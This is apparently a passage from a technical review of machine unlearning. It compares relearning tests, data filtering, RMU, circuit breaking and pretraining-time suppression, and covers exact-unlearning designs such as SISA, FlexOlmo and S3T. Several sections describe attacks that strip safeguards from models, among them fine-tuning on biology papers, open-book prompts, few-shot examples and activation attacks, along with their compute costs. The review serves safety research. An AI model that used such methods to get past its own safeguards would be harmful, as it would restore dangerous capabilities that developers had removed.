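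The regression takes the most compute. Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models for it, but left this training out of their compute comparison because a developer does it only once. Suppose each of these runs takes as much compute as a normal training run, and each deletion takes another 5% of that. Even with 1,000 models, the developer would have to handle about 1,050 deletion requests before the method used less compute than retraining for each request. With 40,000 models, the number would be about 42,000. Both numbers would be much higher if the developer instead retrained once per batch of requests.

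TRAK estimates the effects with about a thousandth of the compute. Its results were worse, but still better than those of earlier unlearning methods. Even the most efficient techniques of this kind take at least about as much compute as training the original model. After many deletions, the model may also have changed so much that the developer has to estimate the effects again.

All of this work was on classifiers with few classes. A language model has many thousands of possible tokens at every step, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that extending the method to it directly would take a great deal of compute.

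### Comparing activations

Khan and colleagues tested whether an unlearned model whose scores move closer to the retrained model's also becomes more like it internally. They made 234 unlearned models using six methods, three learning rates and three starting models.

To compare outputs, they added up the differences from the retrained model in accuracy on the forget and retain questions. For example, one original model got 99% of the forget questions and 95% of the retain questions right, while the retrained one got 81% and 96%, so the distance between them was 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. To compare activations, they measured the distance between the two models' average activations at a late layer on the forget questions.

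An unlearned model counted as "healthy" if it still answered at least 70% of the retain questions correctly, and 170 models did. Of these, 132 (78%) scored closer to the retrained model than the original model did. But the activations of 159 (94%) were further from the retrained model's than the original model's were, by a median of 13% to 31% depending on the setting.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase may just reflect how much fine-tuning changes a model. They also had only one retrained model in each setting, so they couldn't measure how far apart two retrained models would have been. The original and retrained models shared a random seed, which may have made them unusually close. The finding is good evidence that these methods don't reproduce retraining, but weaker evidence that the models still hold the removed knowledge.

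Yong and colleagues account better for chance variation by retraining ten image classifiers. Their similarity score is based on which images a model represents similarly, so it also works for networks whose individual activations don't correspond. They worked out the normal range for retrained models on six measures of this kind. An extra retrained model fell within the range on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth. Six of the seven unlearning methods fell outside the range on all six measures, and the seventh did so on four.

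SCRUB shifted the average activations on the removed class in nearly the same direction as retraining did, but its shift on the classes the model was supposed to keep was partly opposite to retraining's.

Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on five images from the removed class and counted how many passes it took to reach 90% accuracy on that class. The table shows the results for four methods that had appeared to forget the class completely or almost completely. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match with the retrained models.

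| Model | Similarity to retrained models | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D recovered faster than the retrained models and stayed more accurate on other classes, which suggests that they had kept useful information about the removed class. But similarity to the retrained models did not predict the speed of recovery. Amnesiac was by far the least similar and never recovered, while POUR-D was the most similar of the four and recovered faster than SSD. With three runs per method, the order may not be reliable. Still, the table suggests that researchers can't replace a relearning test with a comparison of activations.

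### Copying the retrained model's outputs

The matched model described earlier, which Lee and colleagues trained to copy a retrained model's outputs, is the clearest example of how comparing outputs can lead to the wrong conclusion. They used a 100-million-parameter model for English and Korean, and a 300-million-parameter model for arithmetic.

One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both trained on text that included the unwanted subject until their KL divergence loss was close to zero. The student with random weights was trained on a great deal of Korean text, but it learned little of the language because its targets were the predictions of a model that had never learned Korean.

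For Korean, the 500 steps of the relearning test used about 8 million tokens, under 1% of the Korean text the original model had trained on. For arithmetic, they used about 2 million tokens, which included ordinary English, multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues repeated each run at ten learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, tested the model every five steps and took the best result at each point.

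The student with the original weights relearned faster than both the other student and the retrained model at every learning rate, so the result does not depend on which learning rate is chosen.

The retrained model's smaller training set probably doesn't explain the difference either. In the language setting, the student that started from random weights was just as slow, even though it trained on the full mix of English and Korean. The pattern was the same in arithmetic, where the original and retrained models had equal token budgets.

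The result counts against approximate methods in general, since most of them aim for outputs similar to the retrained model's without having those outputs to copy. The size of the effect in other settings is less certain, because the models were tiny by current standards and the unwanted subjects were broad skills that made up a large part of the training data. The effect might be different for a few hundred dangerous facts in a model a thousand times larger.

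The experiment also raises a doubt about Georgiev and colleagues' method, which starts from the original weights and trains the model to match retrained outputs, just as Lee and colleagues' student did. They conclude that a model with nearly the same outputs as the retrained one exists close to the original weights, which is why the fine-tuning takes so little compute. But a model so close to the original may also relearn quickly, and they evaluated unlearning only through outputs.

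### Designing a relearning test

A relearning test has to be hard enough, because a model that looks robust after a few steps of fine-tuning may recover the knowledge in a longer run. Lee and colleagues found that even methods designed to resist relearning did much worse after 500 steps than after 40. For Li and colleagues' questions on dangerous subjects, Lee and colleagues used seven attacks with different mixes of data, question formats and learning rates.

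Testing at a single learning rate can also make the comparison misleading. No model learns much in the time allowed if the rate is too low, and fine-tuning at too high a rate may damage the model before it recovers anything. The best rate can differ between an unlearned model and a retrained one, so it should be tuned separately for each.

The learning rate used for unlearning can also change which methods come closest to the retrained model. At Khan and colleagues' lowest learning rate, methods that left fewer correct answers on the forget set were generally closer to the retrained model. At the highest rate on MMBench, the order was exactly reversed, because the methods had lowered forget-set accuracy far below the retrained model's. A comparison at one learning rate may therefore mostly reflect which method happened to suit that rate.

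Fine-tuning may teach a model how to take multiple-choice tests, which raises its score without bringing back the removed subject. A model can also memorise which option was right rather than the fact behind it. When Khan and colleagues changed the order of the answers, the gap between the original and retrained models fell from 18–21 points to 5–11 points for two of their three starting models.

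They then trained one model on several orderings of each question, so that it had to learn the content. After unlearning, models trained this way got many forget questions wrong in the usual order. On one benchmark, they still answered 25% of those questions correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On the other, there was almost no difference. So rewording questions can sometimes reveal leftover knowledge without fine-tuning, but finding none doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

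The scoring program also needs checking. One program that Khan and colleagues tested accepted any answer containing the correct letter. When the prompt left out the options, the program gave an untrained model 87% for the correct letters and 84% for deliberately wrong ones. A researcher using it would have concluded that the models had never memorised the forget set.

Finally, the test should measure what else the model can do after relearning. The SCRUB model in the table above recovered the removed class within five passes, but then misclassified every image from the other classes. An attacker who wants a working model would gain little from that. Fine-tuning can also teach a model the subject from scratch, so a fair test measures how much faster the unlearned model improves than a retrained one given the same data and number of steps.

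### When no retrained model exists

A small experiment is enough to answer many questions about methods, and it costs little. By the $6ND$ rule, retraining one of Lee and colleagues' language models takes about $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* runs, that is about 25 minutes on one H100, or roughly $1 at $2.35 an hour. A model this small would probably use the chip less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed, ten retrained models would cost about $100.

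Another option is to fine-tune a larger model on new facts and then remove them, as Maini and colleagues did. But Khan and colleagues warn that knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so a good result on the former may not hold for the latter.

A researcher who has no retrained model can fine-tune the unlearned model on half of the removed facts and test it on the other half. This works only if the facts are unrelated, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with guessing the rest. If the model can then state the facts it wasn't fine-tuned on, it must have kept them through unlearning. A negative result is inconclusive, because the fine-tuning may have been too weak to recover facts the model still holds.

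To test the unlearning of dangerous knowledge learned in pretraining, the best option for most researchers is a released pair of models, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, which were trained on the same number of tokens. A researcher can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one, without paying for either pretraining run.

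Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained on filtered data covers only one subject, and the retrained model comes from a single run with an imperfect filter. If the unlearned model relearns the subject faster when both are fine-tuned on it, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. If it relearns more slowly, the unlearning method may have made it worse at learning in general, so the researcher should also compare how quickly both models learn an unrelated subject through fine-tuning.

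## How well the retrained model itself resists relearning

A relearning test compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, so its result depends on how much fine-tuning the retrained model can withstand. Published figures for models trained on filtered data range from about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to more than 300 million. Much of that range probably comes from differences in how researchers measured recovery. The three studies that compared filtering with unlearning applied to a finished model all found filtering more robust, though by very different amounts.

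### Ten thousand steps on dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on Li and colleagues' 24,453 biology papers, in two passes totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times on each model and tracked the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions. None of the earlier tests they list on models with at least a billion parameters used as many steps.

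For comparison, the unfiltered model was trained with *circuit breaking*, which, like RMU, scrambles activations on unwanted text. It trains small add-on matrices to keep activations on harmless text unchanged and make activations on dangerous text perpendicular to their original direction. Circuit breaking was also tried together with *latent adversarial training*, in which the developer disturbs the activations to draw out unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

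Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking and filtering looked about equally good. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the multiple-choice test, and filtering gave lower scores when the model judged each answer separately. Under fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted relearning much longer, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues.

Fine-tuning on Wikitext, which is general encyclopedia text with little connection to dangerous biology, quickly restored the circuit-breaking models' biosecurity scores but did not change the filtered models' scores. Wikitext could hardly have taught the circuit-breaking models the answers, so they must have had the knowledge all along.

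O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a fixed 305 million tokens. They did not measure how many tokens it would need to reach a chosen score, so the result doesn't show how much more fine-tuning would be enough. The scores also had little room to rise, since even the unfiltered model was only 11 points above guessing on the separate-answer test.

The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, which is roughly 0.2% of the GPU time needed to train one of the models. At $2.35 an hour, the H100 price used earlier, that is about $80. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and that other attacks would probably work better than theirs. They expect good training text to be harder to get than compute, because experts have to collect it. This obstacle would disappear if such collections became easy to obtain.

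### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured relearning by counting the tokens needed to reach a fixed target. They trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and biology articles made up 3.7% of those tokens. A weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which often contain some biology.

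They also tested RMU and gradient masking, which confines knowledge of a subject to chosen weights during training so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted held-out biology articles as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
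| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The model trained on all the data had seen about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered models needed around two-thirds as much to catch up, which is close to learning the subject from scratch, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth as much.

The strict filter removed three more subjects than the weak one, but relearning took only 7 million more tokens. Even that difference may not mean much, because all the step counts are multiples of 25, so 325 and 350 could be consecutive measurements.

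The model trained with gradient masking resisted relearning as well as the strictly filtered model, but it was also slightly worse at predicting general text, and a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were as poor at general text as the gradient-masking model. Later in fine-tuning, the gradient-masking model was learning biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one.

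### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The "effective compute slowdown" that Rathi and Radford report compares two ways of training from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much compute relearning takes. At 1.8 billion parameters, they found a slowdown of about 30 times for filtering out medical documents and 7,000 times for removing medical tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model on filtered data with $C_f$ FLOP, and its loss on medical text is $L_f$. The next step is to find the compute $C_b$ with which a model trained on unfiltered data would have had the same loss. To do this, Rathi and Radford plotted loss against compute for their unfiltered models, with both axes on logarithmic scales, and joined the points with straight lines. The slowdown is then

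$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

(Their appendix prints the fraction the other way up, which would give 1/7,000.)

For example, suppose that unfiltered models trained with $10^{17}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP have medical losses of 4.0 and 3.5, and that a filtered model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP has a loss of 3.7. On the logarithmic scales, 3.7 is about 58% of the way from the first point to the second. $C_b$ is therefore about $10^{17.58}$, or $3.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, and the slowdown is about 260.

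These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. A common rule for using compute well is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes compute grow with the square of the model's size. Under that rule, a 30-fold slowdown means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that it does about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million.

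The larger figure, 7,000, is probably the less reliable of the two. The smallest model in Rathi and Radford's main series has 61 million parameters and would take about 1/900 of the largest model's compute. They also list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, but unless they used it, they had to extend the line well past their smallest model to get that figure.

To measure relearning, they fine-tuned the models on PubMed articles until their loss on medical text matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, compared with a model treated with RMU,

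- document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens,
- loss masking required 3 times as many, and
- token removal required 13 times as many.

Undoing token removal took about nine times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, although token removal's slowdown was more than 200 times as large. A larger slowdown seems to go with more robustness, but comparing slowdowns greatly overstates the difference in robustness.

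A high loss before fine-tuning is an even worse guide to resistance to relearning. The RMU model began with a loss of 10.7 on medical text, three times that of the token-removal model, but most of the difference disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute. This share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage may keep growing with model size.

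### Training against the subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked in *DETER* whether a developer could make relearning even harder than filtering alone does by using some of the removed text as a negative example while training the model.

They also chose medicine as the subject, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones until these made up 20% of all tokens. They trained on the rest in the usual way, but before every fiftieth step they added one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5% of the corpus. In its simplest form, the procedure alternates between two updates:

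$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\text{retained text}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \leftarrow w + c\,\eta \, \nabla \ell(\text{medical text})$$

The second update is the gradient ascent. Its strength is set by $c$, which was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest.

Gradient ascent on a finished model can easily ruin it. Here, 50 ordinary training steps follow each ascent step and repair most of the damage to other subjects. One extra step for every 50 adds about 2% to the training compute.

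Training programs keep a running average of recent gradients to smooth their updates. Glarou and Jaggi kept a separate average for each of the two kinds of step. When they used a single shared average in a 113-million-parameter model, its loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, and the model was no harder to fine-tune on medicine.

They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed until it predicted held-out PubMed articles as well as the unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

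| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain on medicine as filtering alone did. The suppressed model's loss on ordinary web text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Its loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone, so this neighbouring subject suffered some damage.

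Unlike the other studies, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so the RMU column measures what RMU adds to filtering. Relearning took a third to a half more fine-tuning. They also tried gradient ascent on the finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same medical documents, but this added only 6%. The same kind of update during pretraining made the model over 13 times as hard to retrain, so most of the benefit seems to come from when the updates are made.

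The factor of 20 is imprecise because 0.10 million tokens is only two or three fine-tuning steps in this setup, so one step more or less would change the ratio considerably. Glarou and Jaggi also stress that the absolute amounts are small. Every model they tested reached the unfiltered model's loss, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training tokens.

When they continued fine-tuning the two largest models to 0.08% of their pretraining tokens, the model with suppression was still worse at medical questions than the one with document filtering alone, but no longer worse than the one with token filtering. The two methods could be combined, but they have not tried it.

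They pretrained each model only once and tested only one subject, which was not dangerous. They also used a lower suppression strength for the largest model, so the rise from 1.58 to 2.09 million tokens does not isolate the effect of size. They did not vary the quality of the classifier. A classifier mistake could do more harm here than in ordinary filtering, because the model would train against a useful document instead of just missing it.

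### Why 300 million and 0.10 million tokens can both be right

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning for about 3,000 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model took to return to the unfiltered model's loss, though the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology close to weapons | Medicine |
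| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | About 21 billion |
| Filter | Keyword list, partly with a classifier | Classifier alone |
| Measure | Questions answered correctly | Loss on PubMed articles |
| End of the test | Fixed budget of 305 million tokens | Unfiltered model's loss, reached after 0.10 million |

The best-supported explanation is that the studies used different measures. Once their filtered models had caught up on PubMed articles, Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the models predicted the correct answers to medical questions. The 521-million-parameter model's loss on those answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterwards. The two smaller models did not improve either. So a model can regain its ability to predict medical text without getting any better at answering medical questions, and a test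 like O'Brien and colleagues' would have shown that these models still lacked medical knowledge. The check did not include the largest model, and it measured the loss on answers, not the share of questions answered correctly.

The filtered model also started very close to the recovery threshold. Before any fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. A few steps of fine-tuning may have closed that gap by teaching the model how biomedical articles are written, while teaching it little medicine. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results on medical questions.

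It would also help explain why Shilov and colleagues, who measured text loss on an even smaller model, needed 85 million tokens or more. Their unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, so it had already trained on text in the style of the test. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it had no such advantage on PubMed. Whatever the reason, the Wikipedia result shows that measuring text loss does not always give a small token count.

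The measured effects of two further differences are far too small to explain a factor of 3,000. When Glarou and Jaggi repeated the experiment with a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, the filtered 113-million-parameter model needed 0.27 million tokens instead of 0.13 million. Filtering tokens instead of documents raised the count for the largest model from 0.10 million to 0.23 million.

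Model size does not seem to be the explanation within the range Glarou and Jaggi tested, since the count for document filtering barely changed between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. Nobody has checked whether this holds up to 6.9 billion. The strength of the attack may matter too. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that made each model relearn fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report results at one rate, although they say they tried to make their attacks as strong as possible.

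The difference in subject is the hardest to assess. Medicine is broad and overlaps with biology and everyday health writing, so a filtered model still has a lot of related knowledge to build on. The biosecurity questions often require precise facts that appear in few documents and could not be worked out from general knowledge. Those facts could be slower to relearn, but no experiment has compared the two subjects under the same conditions.

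Much of this would be fairly easy to test. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so a researcher could repeat the fine-tuning and record both question accuracy and text loss. If the loss on biology papers fell to the unfiltered model's level within the first few steps while accuracy stayed low, the choice of measure and threshold would explain most of the gap.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

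A model that resists fine-tuning can still use information that a user gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in Li and colleagues' collection. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and easy with it. Each model then took the test twice, once without the abstract ("closed-book") and once with it in the prompt ("open-book").

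The filtered models did well on the open-book test. They had never learned the subject, but they could still find the answer in a passage about it. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models made with gradient masking.

When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models gave few correct answers even with the abstract in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever that text comes from. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test. This is consistent with the earlier results, since fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and leaves a filtered model that can still use information in its prompt.

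The risk depends on how easily a user can find the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model's search tool can find it, a person could use the same tool directly. A more capable model might help more, for instance by combining many papers or explaining the difficult parts, but their 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test that. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might pick up a removed capability from a few examples in the prompt.

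A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by training one filtered model for everyone and giving only verified researchers access to a database of sensitive papers.

### Adding other safeguards to filtering

Filtering and circuit breaking also complement each other against attacks that put solved examples in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models 16 solved biosecurity questions in this way, the filtered models answered new questions less accurately than the unfiltered model, as intended, but more accurately than the circuit-breaking models. Models with both safeguards resisted the attack.

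Combining filtering with circuit breaking also helped against attacks that alter a model's activations directly. These attacks had been surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, though not when the models judged each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues again suspect that the models were exploiting the multiple-choice format. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made little difference against fine-tuning.

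Another combination, filtering plus training on false biology, failed. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that a model taught false biology might be harder to retrain than one taught none. They had Claude rewrite the unwanted papers in two ways and mixed the results into the annealing data. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other had drastic changes and constant references to school-level cell biology.

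The resulting models seemed to relearn the subject slightly more slowly, but their scores on the biosecurity questions often went up, even though the papers they were trained on contained wrong facts. O'Brien and colleagues think the papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them pick up on cues in the questions. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that contradicted one another, so the models never learned a coherent false account.

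### Is the retrained model a ceiling?

When the goal is to remove a capability, other models can resist relearning better than the retrained model does. Glarou and Jaggi's models with suppression needed up to 20 times as much fine-tuning to relearn as models trained with only the medical documents removed, and they lost little general ability. Even RMU added some resistance when they applied it to a filtered model. The retrained model's resistance also depends on the filter, since token filtering produced more resistance than document filtering in both studies that compared them.

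All of these improvements came from models pretrained on filtered data. Circuit breaking and RMU, when applied to a finished, unfiltered model, both did worse than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression helped a 113-million-parameter model without any filtering, but they applied it throughout the later part of pretraining. A developer about to train a new model could therefore try to exceed the standard for about 2% more compute. For a developer who already has a trained model and cannot afford another pretraining run, matching the retrained model would be a better result than any of these methods has achieved.

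In data deletion, any difference from the retrained model is an error, and Shilov and colleagues likewise do not aim to outperform perfect filtering. Suppression makes this difference large. Before fine-tuning, it left the largest model's PubMed loss 8 points above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for filtering alone. Suppression also would not honor a person's deletion request, because the company would still be training on their records, though to raise the model's loss on them rather than lower it.

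## Training so that data can be removed later at low cost

Retraining is expensive because, in an ordinary model, every weight may depend on every document. A developer who expects to remove data can organise training so that each document affects only a known part of the model, and later retrain or discard only that part. The developer has to choose this method before training starts, and it usually has some drawback even if nobody ever asks for a removal.

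### Many models that vote

The best-known method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) split the training data at random into equal parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each. To classify a new example, they run all the models and take the most common answer. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

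This is exact unlearning, because the other models never used the record and the affected model is retrained without it. But the reference here is a retrained set of voting models, which might be less accurate than a single model trained on all the remaining data.

With $S$ shards of equal size, one deletion requires retraining on only $1/S$ of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce retraining a little further by dividing each shard into $R$ slices. They train the model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice. After a deletion, training resumes from the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on the deleted record.

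The expected saving from slices takes a few lines to work out. Stage $i$ trains on $i$ slices, so its work is proportional to $i$, and the whole shard takes $1 + 2 + \dots + R = R(R+1)/2$ units. The developer has to repeat stage $i$ if the deleted record was in any of the first $i$ slices, which has probability $i/R$. The expected share of the shard's training to repeat is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{R} i \cdot \frac{i}{R}}{R(R+1)/2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

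Even with very many slices, slicing saves on average only a third of the work of retraining a shard, because deleting data from an early slice means redoing nearly all of that shard's training. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, one deletion takes about $0.673/20$, or 3.4%, of the work of full retraining.

### Why 100 random documents reach almost every shard

Most of this saving disappears when the developer has to remove many documents at once. Each document has a $1/S$ chance of being in a particular shard, so the shard escapes all $K$ deletions with probability $(1 - 1/S)^K$. The expected number of shards to retrain is

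$$S\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right]$$

With 20 shards and 100 documents, $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so the developer has to retrain about 19.9 of the 20 shards.

| Documents removed at once | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Shards to retrain, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (5%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 10 | 8.0 (40%) | 10 (1%) |
| 100 | 19.9 (99%) | 95 (9.5%) |
| 1,000 | 20 (100%) | 632 (63%) |

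Slices don't help much here either, because each shard loses five documents on average, and the earliest is usually in one of the first slices. Even with very many slices, the whole job would take about 92% of the work of full retraining.

Bourtoule and colleagues also found that the benefit disappears beyond about three requests per shard. They note that real requests are rare, about one per million records. That is less reassuring for a language model, because the saving depends on the number of documents removed, not their share of the data. At that rate, requests would remove 410 of the 410 million documents in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus, enough to affect all 20 shards.

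Grouping data that is likely to be removed together can greatly reduce retraining. If 100 documents belong to one publisher and the developer has kept that publisher's work in a single shard, removing them means retraining one shard instead of 19.9. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version of this for a case where people in some countries were more likely to request deletion. They put the records most likely to be deleted in fewer, smaller shards, which reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warn that if members of some groups ask for deletion more often, grouping their data could make the predictions less fair.

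If the training data is grouped by subject, a model trained only on chemistry would answer chemistry questions best, but the 19 other models could outvote it. The developer then needs a way to choose which model to use for each input.

SISA's exact guarantee holds when deletion requests don't depend on the trained models, according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). If people ask for deletion because of a model's output about them, the set of remaining records can carry information about earlier models. The paper shows that a guarantee is possible in this case if the developer draws the shards independently, so that the same record can be in several.

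### What sharding costs in accuracy

Models trained on less data are weaker, and voting recovers only some of the lost accuracy. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on two fairly simple tasks, classifying shopping records and recognising house numbers in photographs. Their method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 removal requests on the shopping data, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on the house numbers.

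ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was much harder. A single model had the right class among its top five predictions 92.9% of the time. Sharding lowered this by 16 points on average with voting and by 12 points with averaged probabilities, probably because 20 shards leave each model only about 64 photographs per class.

Starting each shard's model from one already trained on public data greatly reduced the accuracy lost to sharding. When models pretrained on ImageNet were trained on a smaller image dataset split into 10 shards, top-1 accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower than without sharding. But the sharding doesn't cover the pretrained model's own training data, so removing a photograph from that data would mean retraining everything from scratch.

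If nobody requests a deletion, SISA takes roughly as much training compute as a single model of the same size, since the shards together hold the same data. The main drawbacks are lower accuracy and more compute per query, because all the models have to run. A developer who used 20 shards for a *Deep Ignorance* model would have 20 models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on only 27.5 billion tokens, and answering a question would take 20 times the compute. Storage is cheap by comparison. A thousand checkpoints at 13.8 gigabytes each would cost about $320 a month at the Amazon price that Bourtoule and colleagues quote, not counting the optimizer's state, which must also be saved to resume training.

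Voting on a label doesn't directly suit a model that writes text. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) replaces voting with different rules for other tasks, such as adding up the models' answers when the task is to count. For language models, averaging the next-token probabilities would be a natural choice.

*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops variants of SISA for removing a whole class from a classifier. This is hard when data is assigned to shards at random, because nearly every shard will contain examples of the class.

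### Expert modules that a data owner can withdraw

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, apply the idea of grouping by owner to language models. They use a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer has several alternative feedforward networks (the experts) and a small router that chooses among them for each token. If $M_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s output for input $x$, and $r_i$ is a list of numbers that describes what the expert is good for, the layer outputs

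$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} \text{softmax}(r_i \cdot x)\, M_i(x)$$

The sum covers only the $k$ experts with the highest scores $r_i \cdot x$, weighted so that better matches count for more.

An ordinary mixture of experts trains all its experts together, so each may depend on all the data. Shi and colleagues first train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner then copies the model's feedforward networks and trains the copy on their own data alongside the public version, which stays frozen, as does the rest of the model, including attention. Because each expert is trained to work with the same public model, the experts work reasonably well with one another when the developer combines them.

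The developer can withdraw a dataset without any training by deleting its expert and the matching $r_i$. When Shi and colleagues did this for news articles, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

The removal is exact for the owner's data if the developer only assembles the experts. Shi and colleagues also describe an optional final step that tunes the whole router on public text with all the experts in place. If the developer later deletes an expert, the remaining router entries could still carry a slight influence from it, so exact removal would require skipping this step or repeating it without that expert. Skipping it lowered the average score on 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

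The method does not make public pretraining data easier to remove. Removing one web page from the trillion tokens would still require retraining the public model and then every expert built on it. Removing one document from an owner's dataset while keeping the rest requires retraining the owner's expert on its 50 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many as the public model used.

Even if nobody withdraws any data, the model loses some quality and is slower to use. A smaller version with four experts scored 47.8 on average. An unrestricted mixture trained jointly on all the same data scored 51.5, but used twice the training compute. Another unrestricted mixture, trained with equal compute on half the data, scored 46.3. The full model uses about 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters on each token, nearly three times as many as the public model.

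### Adapters that switch off

Many companies never pretrain a model and only fine-tune one on private records. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, designed a method for them called S3T. It uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that change what a layer computes while the original weights stay fixed:

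$$W = \overline{W} + X^{\top} Y$$

Here $\overline{W}$ is the frozen matrix, and $X$ and $Y$ are much smaller matrices that the developer trains. Setting either to zero restores the original layer.

As in SISA, the developer divides the data into shards and slices and trains a separate model for each shard. Within a shard, the developer trains the last layer's adapter on slice 1, freezes it, then trains the adapter in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the model. If someone withdraws a record from slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and every adapter trained after it, and keeps using the first two, so the service doesn't have to stop for retraining.

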